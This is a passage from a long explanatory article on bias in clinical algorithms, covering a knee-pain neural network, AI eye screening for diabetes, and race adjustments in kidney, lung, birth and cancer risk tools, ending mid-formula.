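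On this view, changing a label leaves the underlying problem in place, because the institutions that produced the unequal records still decide what to build and whom it serves. A 2026 editorial in *The Lancet Digital Health* similarly argues that bias extends far beyond technical fairness metrics and that hospitals must also consider the setting in which they use a tool, according to GMJ News' *Algorithmic bias in health care extends far beyond fairness metrics* (2026). Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026) points out that in southern Africa, an apparently objective measure of need may reflect who can reach a clinic. Adjusting a threshold does not help people who cannot get to one.

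The reply is that researchers found each of these faults by measuring it, and that a measured fault in a tool would be much easier to fix than a mistaken assumption held by thousands of doctors. Benner and colleagues calculate that oximeters with single-wavelength light sources could reduce the error from melanin. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who narrowed a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views, which does not require knowing a patient's race. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, reduced age gaps in underdiagnosis by erasing demographic information from the data their models used.

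These repairs are promising, but most have been tried only in calculations, simulations or stored data. They also depend on an independent measure of the truth. Arterial blood tests provide one for oximeters. Finding illnesses that radiologists missed requires paying experts to re-read old X-rays, and finding illnesses in people who were never scanned requires testing them.

A fault may go unrepaired even when checking for it is cheap and reliable. Tobin and Jubran reported in 1990 that oximeters were almost two and a half times less accurate in Black patients. Thirty-six years later, the FDA's stricter testing recommendations were still a draft. This history supports the engineers' claim that they can measure such faults, but it also supports the critics' claim that institutions can leave a known fault in place for decades.

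## The case that tools can reduce disparities

Measuring a doctor's bias is harder than measuring an oximeter's. The experiment in which nurses judged an invented patient's back pain showed how nurses judged it on average, not how any particular nurse would treat patients. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and Obermeyer, a doctor, argue that algorithms are easier to correct than people for this reason. An investigator can run a tool on thousands of past cases and change one detail at a time to see its effect, because the tool gives the same answer to the same case every time. If the tool's developers chose the wrong outcome for it to predict, as with the cost score, they can retrain it and send the new version to every hospital that uses it.

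The optimists also make the bolder claim that a tool can learn from patients instead of from past judgements of them. A model trained on patients' reported symptoms might find something radiologists never knew to look for, instead of repeating their oversights.

### Training a network on patients' pain

Osteoarthritis of the knee, in which the joint gradually deteriorates, affects about one in eight American women over 60 and one in ten men. Black patients report considerably more pain from it than white patients. Radiologists rate the damage on an X-ray from 0 to 4, called the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, and Black patients report more pain even at the same grade. Many researchers attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress or isolation. This assumes that the grade captures everything in a knee that hurts, but its inventors developed it decades ago in white British populations.

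A team led by Emma Pierson, including Mullainathan and Obermeyer, tested the assumption in 2021. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) describe the resulting tool as a new kind because its developers built it specifically to remedy a disparity.

Pierson and colleagues used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health that followed people aged 45 to 79 who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Their data covered 4,172 patients, each seen up to five times over four years. At each visit the patients answered a questionnaire about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it fully. The answers produce a score from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning no pain.

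The researchers trained a neural network on the X-rays of 2,877 patients to predict these scores. The network received only the image as input, with no information about race, income or the radiologist's grade. The researchers also trained it to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists look for, to steer it towards medically relevant parts of the image. They then tested it on the other 1,295 patients, 16% of whom were Black.

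In this test group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of the other patients, 97% of whom were white. To see how much of the gap the X-rays could account for, the researchers compared patients whose knees had the same severity, measured first by the standard grade and then by the network's prediction. They did the same for the gaps by income and education. The table shows the percentage of each gap that disappeared in these comparisons.

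| Gap in pain score | No allowance for severity | Same standard grade | Same network prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 (9%) | 6.1 (43%) |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. The network accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between knees (R-squared 0.16), and the standard grade accounted for 10%. A weak predictor can still account for much of the difference between two groups' averages, but a doctor could not use the network to decide whether a particular patient is telling the truth about their pain.

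Pierson and colleagues then retrained the network without any Black patients. This version reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times as much for versions trained on the same number of patients with Black patients included. The researchers concluded that much of the network's advantage came from the diversity of the patients it was trained on.

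The researchers also simulated how the new measure might change eligibility for knee replacement. The surgery relieves pain, and surgeons perform it more often on patients with worse grades, although formal guidelines require only some visible damage. Black patients in the study had 0.78 times the odds of having knee surgery and 2.17 times the odds of taking opioids. The simulation counted a knee as potentially eligible if the patient reported severe pain and the X-ray showed severe disease. When the researchers replaced the standard grade with the network's score, keeping the total number of "severe" X-rays the same, the share of Black patients' knees that were potentially eligible rose from 11% to 22%.

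This doubling refers only to potential eligibility for an operation. Some of these patients might not want one, because "severe" pain here means any score of 86.1 or below, a generous cut-off on a scale where 100 is no pain. Pierson and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative because they did not see how surgeons made their decisions and could not test whether the newly eligible patients would benefit.

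### Did the network find damage, or recognise the patient?

Pierson and colleagues inferred that much of the unexplained pain comes from inside the knee. But an X-ray may also reveal who the patient is, and training a network to predict pain can lead it to use that information.

Suppose Black and white patients' knees are equally damaged, and Black patients' pain is 10 points worse for reasons unrelated to their knees. A network detects damage correctly, but it also detects race, and it reduces its errors by adding 5 points to the pain it predicts for Black patients. If a Black patient and a white patient get the same prediction, the white patient's knee must have enough extra damage to cause 5 more points of pain. The Black patient's pain will therefore be 5 points worse instead of 10. An analyst would conclude that knee damage explains half the racial gap, when it explains none.

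Networks can recognise race in X-rays of other body parts. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify patients' self-reported race and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms, although radiologists generally believe the task is almost impossible. Body weight, bone density and disease did not explain the result, and the models did better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. The collections included chests, hands and necks but no knees, though the result probably holds for knees too.

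Two other studies used the same knee X-rays as Pierson and colleagues. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained a network that could tell which clinic had taken an X-ray with over 95% accuracy. Patients and their outcomes differed between clinics, so a network could use the clinic as a clue to the patient's health. Hill, Koback and Peter Schilling then trained models to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The models did surprisingly well, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. They relied on patterns such as differences between X-ray machines, which happened to correlate with differences between patients, and not on any sign of diet in the knee. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It was hard to prevent, because when the team stopped a model from using one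 shortcut, it used another.

Pierson and colleagues published before these studies but had anticipated much of the problem:

- The network's score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and within each of these groups it did so better than the standard grade. So the network was not only recognising race. This doesn't rule out the mixture in the example above, where the network detects both damage and race.
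- They trained the network on four of the study's five clinics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each clinic. The share of the racial gap it accounted for fell to 31% on average, compared with 7% for the standard grade. A network can't use the quirks of a clinic it has never seen, so those quirks probably explain some of the original 43% but not most of it.
- They made a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced the prediction, and the joint itself stood out. This is weak evidence, because the bean model came with misleading heat maps too, as *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* points out.

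The retraining without Black patients is more informative than any of these, though Pierson and colleagues ran it for another purpose. A network trained this way cannot have learned to add points for being Black, yet it still accounted for roughly a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade. They attribute the drop from the full network's result to the loss of examples of painful features that are more common in Black patients' knees. A sceptic could attribute it to the loss of a shortcut, in which the full network inferred that a patient was Black and added points for it. The published results fit both explanations.

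MRI scans were available for 22% of the observations. In that subset, radiologists' MRI scores, which also cover cartilage and bone marrow, accounted for only 2% of the racial gap, while the network's scores from plain X-rays accounted for 52%. Either the network detected something that radiologists miss even on a much more detailed scan, or part of what it detected was not damage. Pierson and colleagues could not identify which features the network used, and Grote and Keeling object that the explanation based on the knee lacks a causal account.

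The standard grade seems to miss something painful in Black patients' knees, since every version of the test explained more of the pain gap than the grade's 9%. But a cautious estimate is that the X-ray explains between a fifth and a third of the gap, not 43%.

### Who gets a new knee

Pierson and colleagues wrote that other researchers needed to validate their findings in independent populations. *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024) describes a collection suitable for this, with 503,261 knee X-rays from 83,011 patients of an Atlanta health system, 40.4% of them African American, and the patients' pain scores and later procedures.

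Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, used these data to study who received a knee replacement. Their results bear on the network's premise that decisions about surgery depend more on the X-ray than on the patient's pain, though they did not retest the network itself. Software divided about 20,000 patients with recorded knee pain into three groups based on age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. In one group, which was 54% Black, the average pain score was 8.1 out of 10 although the X-rays showed only moderate damage. In another, which was 59% white, the damage was worse but the average pain score was only 4.0. Within a year, 12.6% of the group with more pain had a knee replaced, compared with 20.1% of the group with more damage.

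White patients also had knee replacements at 1.5 times the rate of Black patients with similar X-ray grades, pain, age and sex. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues had no information about insurance, income or whether patients wanted surgery, so they could not say how much of this difference is a disparity. Still, a better X-ray score would probably not equalise surgery rates by itself, since Black patients had fewer operations even at the same grade.

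The two teams also draw nearly opposite lessons about patients whose pain exceeds their visible damage. Pierson and colleagues see them as people with damage that the standard grade doesn't capture, some of whom may need surgery. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues compare them to patients whose nervous systems amplify pain, and suggest referring them early for pain treatment instead of repeatedly treating the joint. Each team could be right about different patients. A trial could settle the matter by offering surgery to patients with a low standard grade and a high network score, and measuring whether their pain improves.

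### The limits of pain scores as labels

Using a patient-reported outcome, such as the knee questionnaire, avoids relying on the doctor's opinion, but one problem is that a tool can learn only from patients who answered. In the Emory data, 13,523 of the 33,553 patients with osteoarthritis (40%) had no knee pain score within 90 days of their X-ray. If clinics ask some groups less often, or some patients are too ill, too busy or not fluent enough in English to reply, their pain is missing from the training data. Pierson and colleagues had much more complete data because their patients had volunteered for a research study with scheduled visits, but volunteers are unlikely to be typical of everyone with a painful knee.

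People may also use the same scale differently. Mickle, Domenico and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating factors contributing to disparities in pain-related experiences*, studied 468 people with knee pain in Florida and Alabama. They pressed a nylon filament against each person's skin with the same force, once and then ten times in a row, and asked for a pain rating from 0 to 100 after each stage. On the knee, the repetition raised Black participants' ratings by 23 points on average and white participants' by 14. On the back of the hand, the increases were 20 and 8, a difference that knee arthritis can't explain. The Black participants may have felt more pain or chosen higher numbers for the same feeling, and no test can separate the two.

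Mickle and colleagues decline to call this a racial difference. In their sample, Black participants lived in more deprived areas, and 83% had incomes below $50,000, compared with 54% of white participants. Income, neighbourhood, stress and similar factors accounted for 22% of the variation in one measure of knee pain. After the researchers also allowed for age, weight and pain elsewhere in the body, group membership accounted for only another 5% of the variation. This supports the older view that much of the gap has causes outside the knee, and it is compatible with Pierson and colleagues' results, which left more than half of the gap unexplained.

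If one group did use higher numbers for the same pain, the scores would have label bias, as cost does. A network that receives only an X-ray could give that group higher predictions for the same knees only if it could recognise the group from the image. The concern about pain scales is therefore partly the same as the concern about shortcuts.

It is also odd to use a machine to confirm what patients have already said. Kelli Allen, a researcher on arthritis pain who was not involved in the study, told The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* that no X-ray score will match pain perfectly and that patients' own reports remain the best measure. Surgeons can ask whether a knee hurts, so the network's score is useful mainly because they also want visible evidence of damage, which it could supply for some patients who now lack it. But even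 under the simulated rule, 40% of Black patients' knees were in severe pain and still ineligible, down from 51%. Doctors might take those patients less seriously, because two measures, rather than one, would now seem inconsistent with their reported pain.

Grote and Keeling consider the opposite imbalance, in which such a network works better for Black patients than for white ones. This would fail the usual fairness tests, but they argue that it could still be acceptable. The doctor's final decision is what affects the patient, and a tool that is more accurate for Black patients could offset doctors' tendency to underrate their pain. The argument is reasonable in principle, but it depends on how doctors respond to the tool.

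### Eye examinations at the diabetes clinic

Some tools have already widened access to care, mostly by offering tests where patients already go. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can often prevent blindness. Patients need regular eye examinations, but these usually require a separate appointment with an eye specialist, and many patients never go. A newer system photographs the retina at an ordinary diabetes appointment, and software gives a diagnosis during the visit without a doctor reading the image.

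Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested AI screening for diabetic retinopathy in a randomised trial called ACCESS, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. They assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to either an AI eye examination on the spot or a referral to an eye specialist, with a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. About 35% of the patients were Black, and 47% were on Medicaid. Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had been examined, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

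The 100% figure is less impressive because these patients were already at the clinic. The trial shows that removing the extra appointment works, but not that software's diagnoses are fairer than an eye doctor's. A camera at the clinic with a specialist reading the images remotely might have done nearly as well, and Wolf and colleagues recommend that future studies make that comparison.

The effect on racial disparities is also less direct than it appears from the headline. Before the trial, 22 of the 58 Black patients had never had an eye examination, compared with 6 of the 86 white patients, largely because the Black patients had developed diabetes more recently. In the referral group, about 31% of Black patients and 14% of white patients went for their examination, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI examination raised completion to 100%, but the referral group had shown no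 clear racial gap for it to close.

An examination helps only if treatment follows. The software flagged 25 patients, though a specialist's review of the images implies that about 15 of them were false alarms. Of the 25, 16 (64%) saw a specialist. The nine who did not were more likely to be Black and on Medicaid. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but the old gap could reappear at follow-up.

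A trial in Rwanda suggests that quick results help with that step. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes the trial, which included 275 patients whose AI result called for a referral. Researchers told half of them the result immediately and the rest after a person had graded the images. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended the referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. Rural patients were more likely to attend than those from towns. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of six studies published between 2021 and 2024, also includes an American study in which 35.5% of patients followed up after AI-assisted screening, compared with 12% without it.

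In *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024) followed a much larger group, all 17,000-plus adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins Medicine's primary care clinics. Some clinics introduced the AI examination between 2019 and 2021. The table shows the share of patients who had their yearly eye test by either method.

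| Patients | AI clinics, 2019 | AI clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Asian | 61.1% | 60.9% | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| On Medicaid | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| Preferred language not English | 45.5% | 47.7% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

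After adjusting for differences between the patients, Huang and colleagues found that testing rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the AI clinics than at the others. The clinics were not chosen at random, and the pandemic disrupted care between the two years, so other changes may have contributed.

Huang and colleagues emphasise that the gap between Asian and Black patients shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5. But Black and white patients had almost identical rates at the start, and by 2021 Black patients were 6 points ahead. This difference may be fair, because Black people with type 2 diabetes are more likely to develop the eye disease and so need the test more. The clearest gain for a disadvantaged group was among Medicaid patients, who started far behind. Patients who preferred a language other than English barely gained, perhaps because some couldn't follow the explanation of what the camera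 was for.

None of this reaches patients whose clinic doesn't own the equipment. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, note that clinics serving poor, rural and minority communities have been slower to adopt it because it is expensive, takes up space and adds work for staff. The team adapted the software to a cheaper handheld camera to reach these clinics. They tested it on 626 people and found no significant differences in accuracy by race, ethnicity or sex. Abràmoff works with the company that makes the software and is also an author of the two American studies above.

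The cheaper handheld camera photographs less of the retina than the tabletop camera. With the handheld, the software detected 81.5% of patients with the disease, compared with 87.2% in an earlier trial with the tabletop camera, and it missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease. Abràmoff and colleagues calculate that the handheld version will still find more disease overall if it reaches at least 7% more patients, which seems likely. But if wealthier clinics keep the tabletop camera and poorer ones buy the handheld, poorer patients will get the less sensitive test, though it is still much better than the missed appointment it replaces.

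## Should a clinical tool take a patient's race into account?

Neither the cost score nor the knee network used a patient's race as an input. Many older formulas contain a race adjustment, which changes the result according to the patient's recorded race, and American doctors have argued for years about whether to remove it. In November, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reported that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had moved away from tools that use race. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) reports that dozens of tools still use it.

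Race adjustments don't all affect Black patients' care in the same way. The kidney formula made Black patients look healthier than other people with the same blood test result, which delayed their care. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* notes that a common heart disease risk calculator gave Black patients a higher risk than otherwise similar patients, so doctors may have prescribed them more statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs). Removing race from the kidney formula therefore brings Black patients more care, while removing it from the heart calculator may bring them less.

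### One blood test with two results

Doctors describe how well the kidneys clean the blood by the glomerular filtration rate. A rate of 90 or more is normal, and below 15 the kidneys have failed. Measuring it directly is difficult, so laboratories measure creatinine, a by-product of muscle breakdown that the kidneys remove, and estimate the rate from that. NYC Health Department's *Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Inaugural Report* (2022) prints the formula published in 2009:

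estimated rate = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

S is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre, and κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. In someone with failing kidneys, S is well above κ, so the term with the exponent α equals 1. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69, the formula gives 141 × 4.1^−1.209 × 0.993^50 = 18.0. If the laboratory records him as Black, it multiplies the result by 1.159 and reports 20.9.

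*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated rate falls to 20 or they begin dialysis. Waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney. A white man with this blood test result could already build up time, but a Black man with the same result could not until his unadjusted value fell to 17.3. DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* describes a study that estimated the typical delay at six months.

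The multiplier was meant to correct a faulty measurement. Studies in the 1990s found more creatinine in the blood of Black participants, and researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*. If that were right, a formula without the multiplier would underestimate Black patients' kidney function. But some of the studies included few Black patients, and race is a poor guide to how much muscle a person has. The multiplier raised estimated kidney function by the same 15.9% for a slight, elderly Black woman as for a young Black athlete.

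In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex. Its developers dropped the multiplier and recalculated the other terms. The new formula gives the man in the example a result of 19.1, whatever his race. That is 1.8 points lower than before if he is Black and 1.1 points higher if he isn't, so patients who aren't Black now reach the limit of 20 slightly later than they used to.

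If the difference in creatinine is real, a single formula has to underestimate kidney function slightly for Black patients and overestimate it slightly for everyone else. That may still be the better choice, since the two errors have different consequences. A patient whose result is too low sees a kidney specialist early, while one whose result is too high can lose months on the transplant list. The choice is less clear for drugs, because doctors use the same estimate to choose chemotherapy and decide which medicines are safe. A result that is too low can keep a patient from getting a drug that would have helped. Healio's *National Kidney Foundation consensus* (2025) reports that the foundation nevertheless recommends race-free estimates for decisions about medication, and that adjusting them for body size may improve those decisions.

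### Giving back the waiting time

Changing the formula did not by itself restore the waiting time that patients had already lost under the old one. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based estimates in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required every kidney transplant programme to search its waiting list for Black patients whom the old formula had disadvantaged. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) sets out the rules. According to the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2023), a programme has to find an old test result that was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or less without it. The patient then gets credit for the lost waiting time.

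Rohan Khazanchi, a doctor in Boston, and colleagues studied what happened next, using records of 181,314 transplant candidates (HealthDay, 2026). Between January 2023 and June 2025, more than 21,000 Black candidates received credit, a median of 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Of these, 7,484 had received a kidney by the end of the study, though many would have got one without the policy. The change in the transplant rate is a better measure of the policy's effect. The rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates right after the policy began, then levelled off.

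The 1.7 years is much longer than the six-month delay in the earlier study, partly because it includes only people who received credit. Another reason is probably that the credit runs from the date of the old test. Someone who had a qualifying test years ago but whose doctor never mentioned a transplant gets all of that time back, including the part the formula didn't cause, while a white patient whose doctor was equally slow gets nothing. Whether this is unfair depends on how often the inflated result caused the doctor's delay, and old records rarely show that.

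Each donated kidney goes to one person, so moving 21,000 people up a queue moves others down. Yet the transplant rate for non-Black patients did not change significantly. Doctors writing in an accompanying editorial said this was "debunking faulty zero-sum concerns". Khazanchi told Oza that the result may instead reflect the growing supply of kidneys in those years. His caution seems right, because with more kidneys to share, the rate for non-Black patients could have stayed level under the policy but risen without it. But a larger supply alone should help every group, so it doesn't easily explain a jump among Black candidates just as the credits began. Patients who did lose places had held them partly because of a faulty formula.

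Fewer than one in three Black candidates received the credits. Some missed out because nobody diagnosed their kidney disease until their kidneys failed, so they never had a qualifying test. Others had been tested, but nobody could find the results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* counted 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who were eligible for credit. Only 109 received it, and the centre couldn't find the required laboratory records for 104. Most of the rest had already had a transplant, left the list or died. Those who received credit gained between one month and 21 years of waiting time.

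Patients who saw doctors regularly had more old test results on record. Glasgow's *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (2026) reports that Jesse Schold, who studies disparities in transplant surgery, found that the share of patients credited varied between centres. He suggested that better access to care probably meant better access to old results. The policy was meant to remedy unequal care, but it relied on records that unequal care had left incomplete. Khazanchi thinks it may be making some inequities slightly worse for this reason. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) states that, since September 2025, the OPTN has required programmes to write down where they will search for old results and to tell every candidate whether they found any.

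The remedy also uses race, since only candidates registered as Black can qualify. Programmes must therefore document how they confirm a candidate's race, and some commenters on the rule worried that it would exclude candidates with mixed backgrounds. By October 2024, patients had filed at least ten lawsuits over the old formula against the non-profit that runs the network, according to *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility* (Robinson, 2024).

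Kidney doctors argued for years before the change. Vanessa Grubbs, a kidney specialist who campaigned for it, told Oza that some opponents had said a new formula would not resolve disparities in kidney disease. They were right, as white patients still have the highest transplant rate, but that limitation is a weak reason to keep a term that made one of the disparities worse.

### Lung tests and births after a caesarean

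In a lung function test, a patient blows into a machine, and software compares the amount of air with the amount predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations also used race and predicted less air for Black and Asian patients.

Suppose a Black man exhales 3.0 litres in a lung function test. The old race-based equations predict 3.5 litres for him and 4.0 for a similar white man. His result is 86% of the prediction, so a clinic that counts anything under 80% as impaired will consider him healthy. If a race-free equation predicts 3.8 litres for both men, his result drops to 79% and he gets a diagnosis. If the white man exhales 3.1 litres, his result rises from 78% to 82% and he no longer gets one.

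A diagnosis can help or harm the same patient. It may lead to treatment, and it may entitle him to compensation if his work damaged his lungs. Khazanchi has campaigned for remedies for people whose workers' compensation was affected by race-based tests. But an employer who requires a minimum result for a physically demanding job could now turn the patient away, and a surgeon might decide that he has too little lung capacity to survive cancer surgery. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) cites a study of Black patients who needed lung cancer surgery among its reasons for caution about removing race. Whether the man in the example gains overall depends on which of these decisions he faces.

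The change has also been slow. Of eight New York institutions that chose to work on lung tests, five were still planning in 2024, largely because updating the machines and software costs money, according to the Digital Medicine Society's *Removing harmful race-based clinical algorithms*.

The calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean estimates the chance that a woman who has had a caesarean can deliver her next baby vaginally. An older version lowered the estimate for Black and Hispanic women, which could lead doctors to steer them towards another caesarean. Newer versions leave race out, which could help women who want to try for a vaginal birth and whose doctors would have discouraged them. But if the estimate is too optimistic, a woman may have a failed labour and an emergency caesarean when a planned one would have been safer.

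The New York hospitals found that their staff barely used the calculator. Race still influenced how staff advised women, so removing race from the calculator would have changed very little. The Digital Medicine Society adds that a race-free calculator can still introduce bias through inputs such as weight and long-term high blood pressure. It recommends that doctors rely more on talking with the woman about what she wants.

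### Why some hospitals want race out of every tool

In 2021, New York City's health department set up a coalition with 11 partner institutions to end race adjustment in the city's hospitals. The coalition argues mainly that race is a social category with no clear biological boundaries. Genetic ancestry matches the usual racial labels poorly, as KFF also points out, and one in seven American babies is now multiracial and has no obvious place in a formula whose only options are "Black" and "non-Black". The coalition accepts that health differs by race, but attributes this mainly to racism. On this view, building the difference into a formula as if it were natural discourages doctors from looking for its cause.

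The coalition's report gives the example of APOL1, a gene with variants that raise the risk of kidney disease. These variants are common in some African populations and rare in others, and they also occur in Latin America, Europe and Pakistan, although some writers have described them as unique to people of recent African ancestry. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient carries them would learn much more from a genetic test than from the patient's race.

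The same reasoning applies to donated organs. The score that ranks donor kidneys rated those from Black donors lower until the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network removed race from it in June 2024, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *A Kidney Transplant Equity Milestone* (2024).

Thirteen health organisations in the Philadelphia area have agreed to phase out race adjustments in tools for lung, kidney and women's health care, and plan to address 15 tools in all. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health system coalition ends use of race-based algorithms* (2024) reports that more than 721 patients there moved up the transplant list after the kidney formula changed, and that 63 of them received a kidney in 2023.

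These figures support the coalition's position on kidneys but provide no evidence about the other tools. Some critics say removing race could make tools less precise and so worsen care. Advocates reply in the Digital Medicine Society's guide that care can be individual without broad racial categories if it uses the most relevant factors, but this requires someone to have measured those factors.

### A cancer score that worked better with race

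Zink and colleagues studied a case in which an important factor, family history, was poorly recorded. A person whose parent or sibling had colorectal cancer is more likely to get it. But a doctor can record this history only if the patient knows it and someone asks, and earlier studies found that these records were better for white patients.

Zink and colleagues used data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, of whom 69.1% were Black. Most participants were recruited at community health centres in 12 southern states. The last row of the table compares the odds of cancer among participants who reported an affected relative with the odds among other participants of the same race and similar age.

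| | White participants | Black participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported a relative with colorectal cancer | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Did not know | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| Developed the cancer within ten years | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Odds of cancer with a reported family history | 1.74 | 0.98 |

So a reported family history was a clear warning sign for white participants but didn't help predict risk for Black participants. The researchers then built two risk scores from inputs such as age, past screening and smoking. The race-blind score had to give a family history the same weight for everyone, multiplying the odds by 1.26. The race-adjusted score multiplied the odds by 1.80 for white participants and 1.02 for Black participants. It also gave Black participants without a reported family history 1.38 times the odds of similar white participants.

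The race-blind score underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk, and the race-adjusted score was better calibrated for both. Black participants made up 66.1% of the top half of predicted risk under the race-blind score and 74.4% under the race-adjusted one. If a clinic used the score to decide who gets extra screening, removing race would mean that fewer Black patients were offered it.

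The adjustment only slightly improved how well the score ranked individuals, from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The top half of predicted risk is also not a threshold used in practice. Since 2021, a US expert panel has recommended screening for everyone from the age of 45, so the score would matter only for decisions beyond that.

Missing family histories also seem to explain only a small part of the result. If 8.4% of Black participants actually had affected relatives, the same share as among white participants, then about 2.7% of those with no reported family history would have an unrecorded one. If each of these people had 1.8 times the usual risk, the average risk in the group would rise by about 2%, whereas the race term raises the odds by 38%. Zink and colleagues say that unequal screening, access to care and environment probably contribute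 to that term, and on these numbers those factors must account for most of it.

Missing answers also can't explain why a *reported* family history didn't predict risk for Black participants, since those who knew of an affected relative should still have been at higher risk. Wrong answers could explain it, for example if people often named the wrong type of cancer. The pattern held when the researchers treated "don't know" in different ways and when they added income, education and insurance to the analysis, so it doesn't depend on one calculation. Their finding that a score without race underestimated Black participants' risk holds whatever the reason, and it is stronger than their explanation of it.

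### More information and the wrong label

The economist Charles Manski is among those who defend the use of race on more general grounds. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites his work as an example of the view that extra information can't make a prediction worse. On this view, an input that helps to predict the outcome improves the predictions even if it doesn't cause the illness, and the software gives no weight to an input that doesn't help.

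In decision theory, this becomes a claim about patients' welfare. Imagine a treatment that gives 30 points of benefit to a patient who would otherwise fall ill, but whose side effects take 1 point from every patient treated. It is worth giving to anyone whose risk is above 1 in 30, or 3.3%. Two groups of 1,000 patients have the same symptoms, but the risk is 2% in one and 6% in the other. A doctor who can't tell the groups apart sees an average risk of 4% and treats everyone, so the high-risk group gains 800 points and the low-risk group loses 400. A doctor who knows which group a patient belongs to treats only the high-risk group, which still gains 800 points, and the low-risk group loses nothing.

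With a stricter cut-off, the doctor would treat nobody, and the high-risk group would lose a treatment it needed. Either way, ignoring the group makes some patients worse off, whatever the reason for the difference in risk. Anyone who objects to using race here has to justify the worse care to those patients.

The argument assumes that the tool predicts what matters to the patient. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show what can happen when it predicts a proxy instead. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same recorded diagnoses. Next year, patients in group A will average 4 active conditions and those in group B will average 4.5, because doctors have overlooked some of group B's illnesses. At the spending rates in the earlier example, $2,000 per condition for group A and $1,600 for group B, the average cost per patient will be $8,000 in group A and $7,200 in group B.

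A tool that predicts cost without using patients' group as an input predicts $7,600 for everyone. With group added, it correctly predicts $8,000 for one group and $7,200 for the sicker group, and so ranks the sicker group lower. Adding this accurate input improves the prediction of cost but makes the choice of patients worse.

The mathematics is fairly simple. Call the true outcome Y, and let D be the amount by which the new input changes a patient's prediction. Among patients who are alike on the other inputs, D averages out to zero. Adding the input then changes the average squared error in predicting Y by

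E[D²] − 2 × E[Cov(D, Y)]

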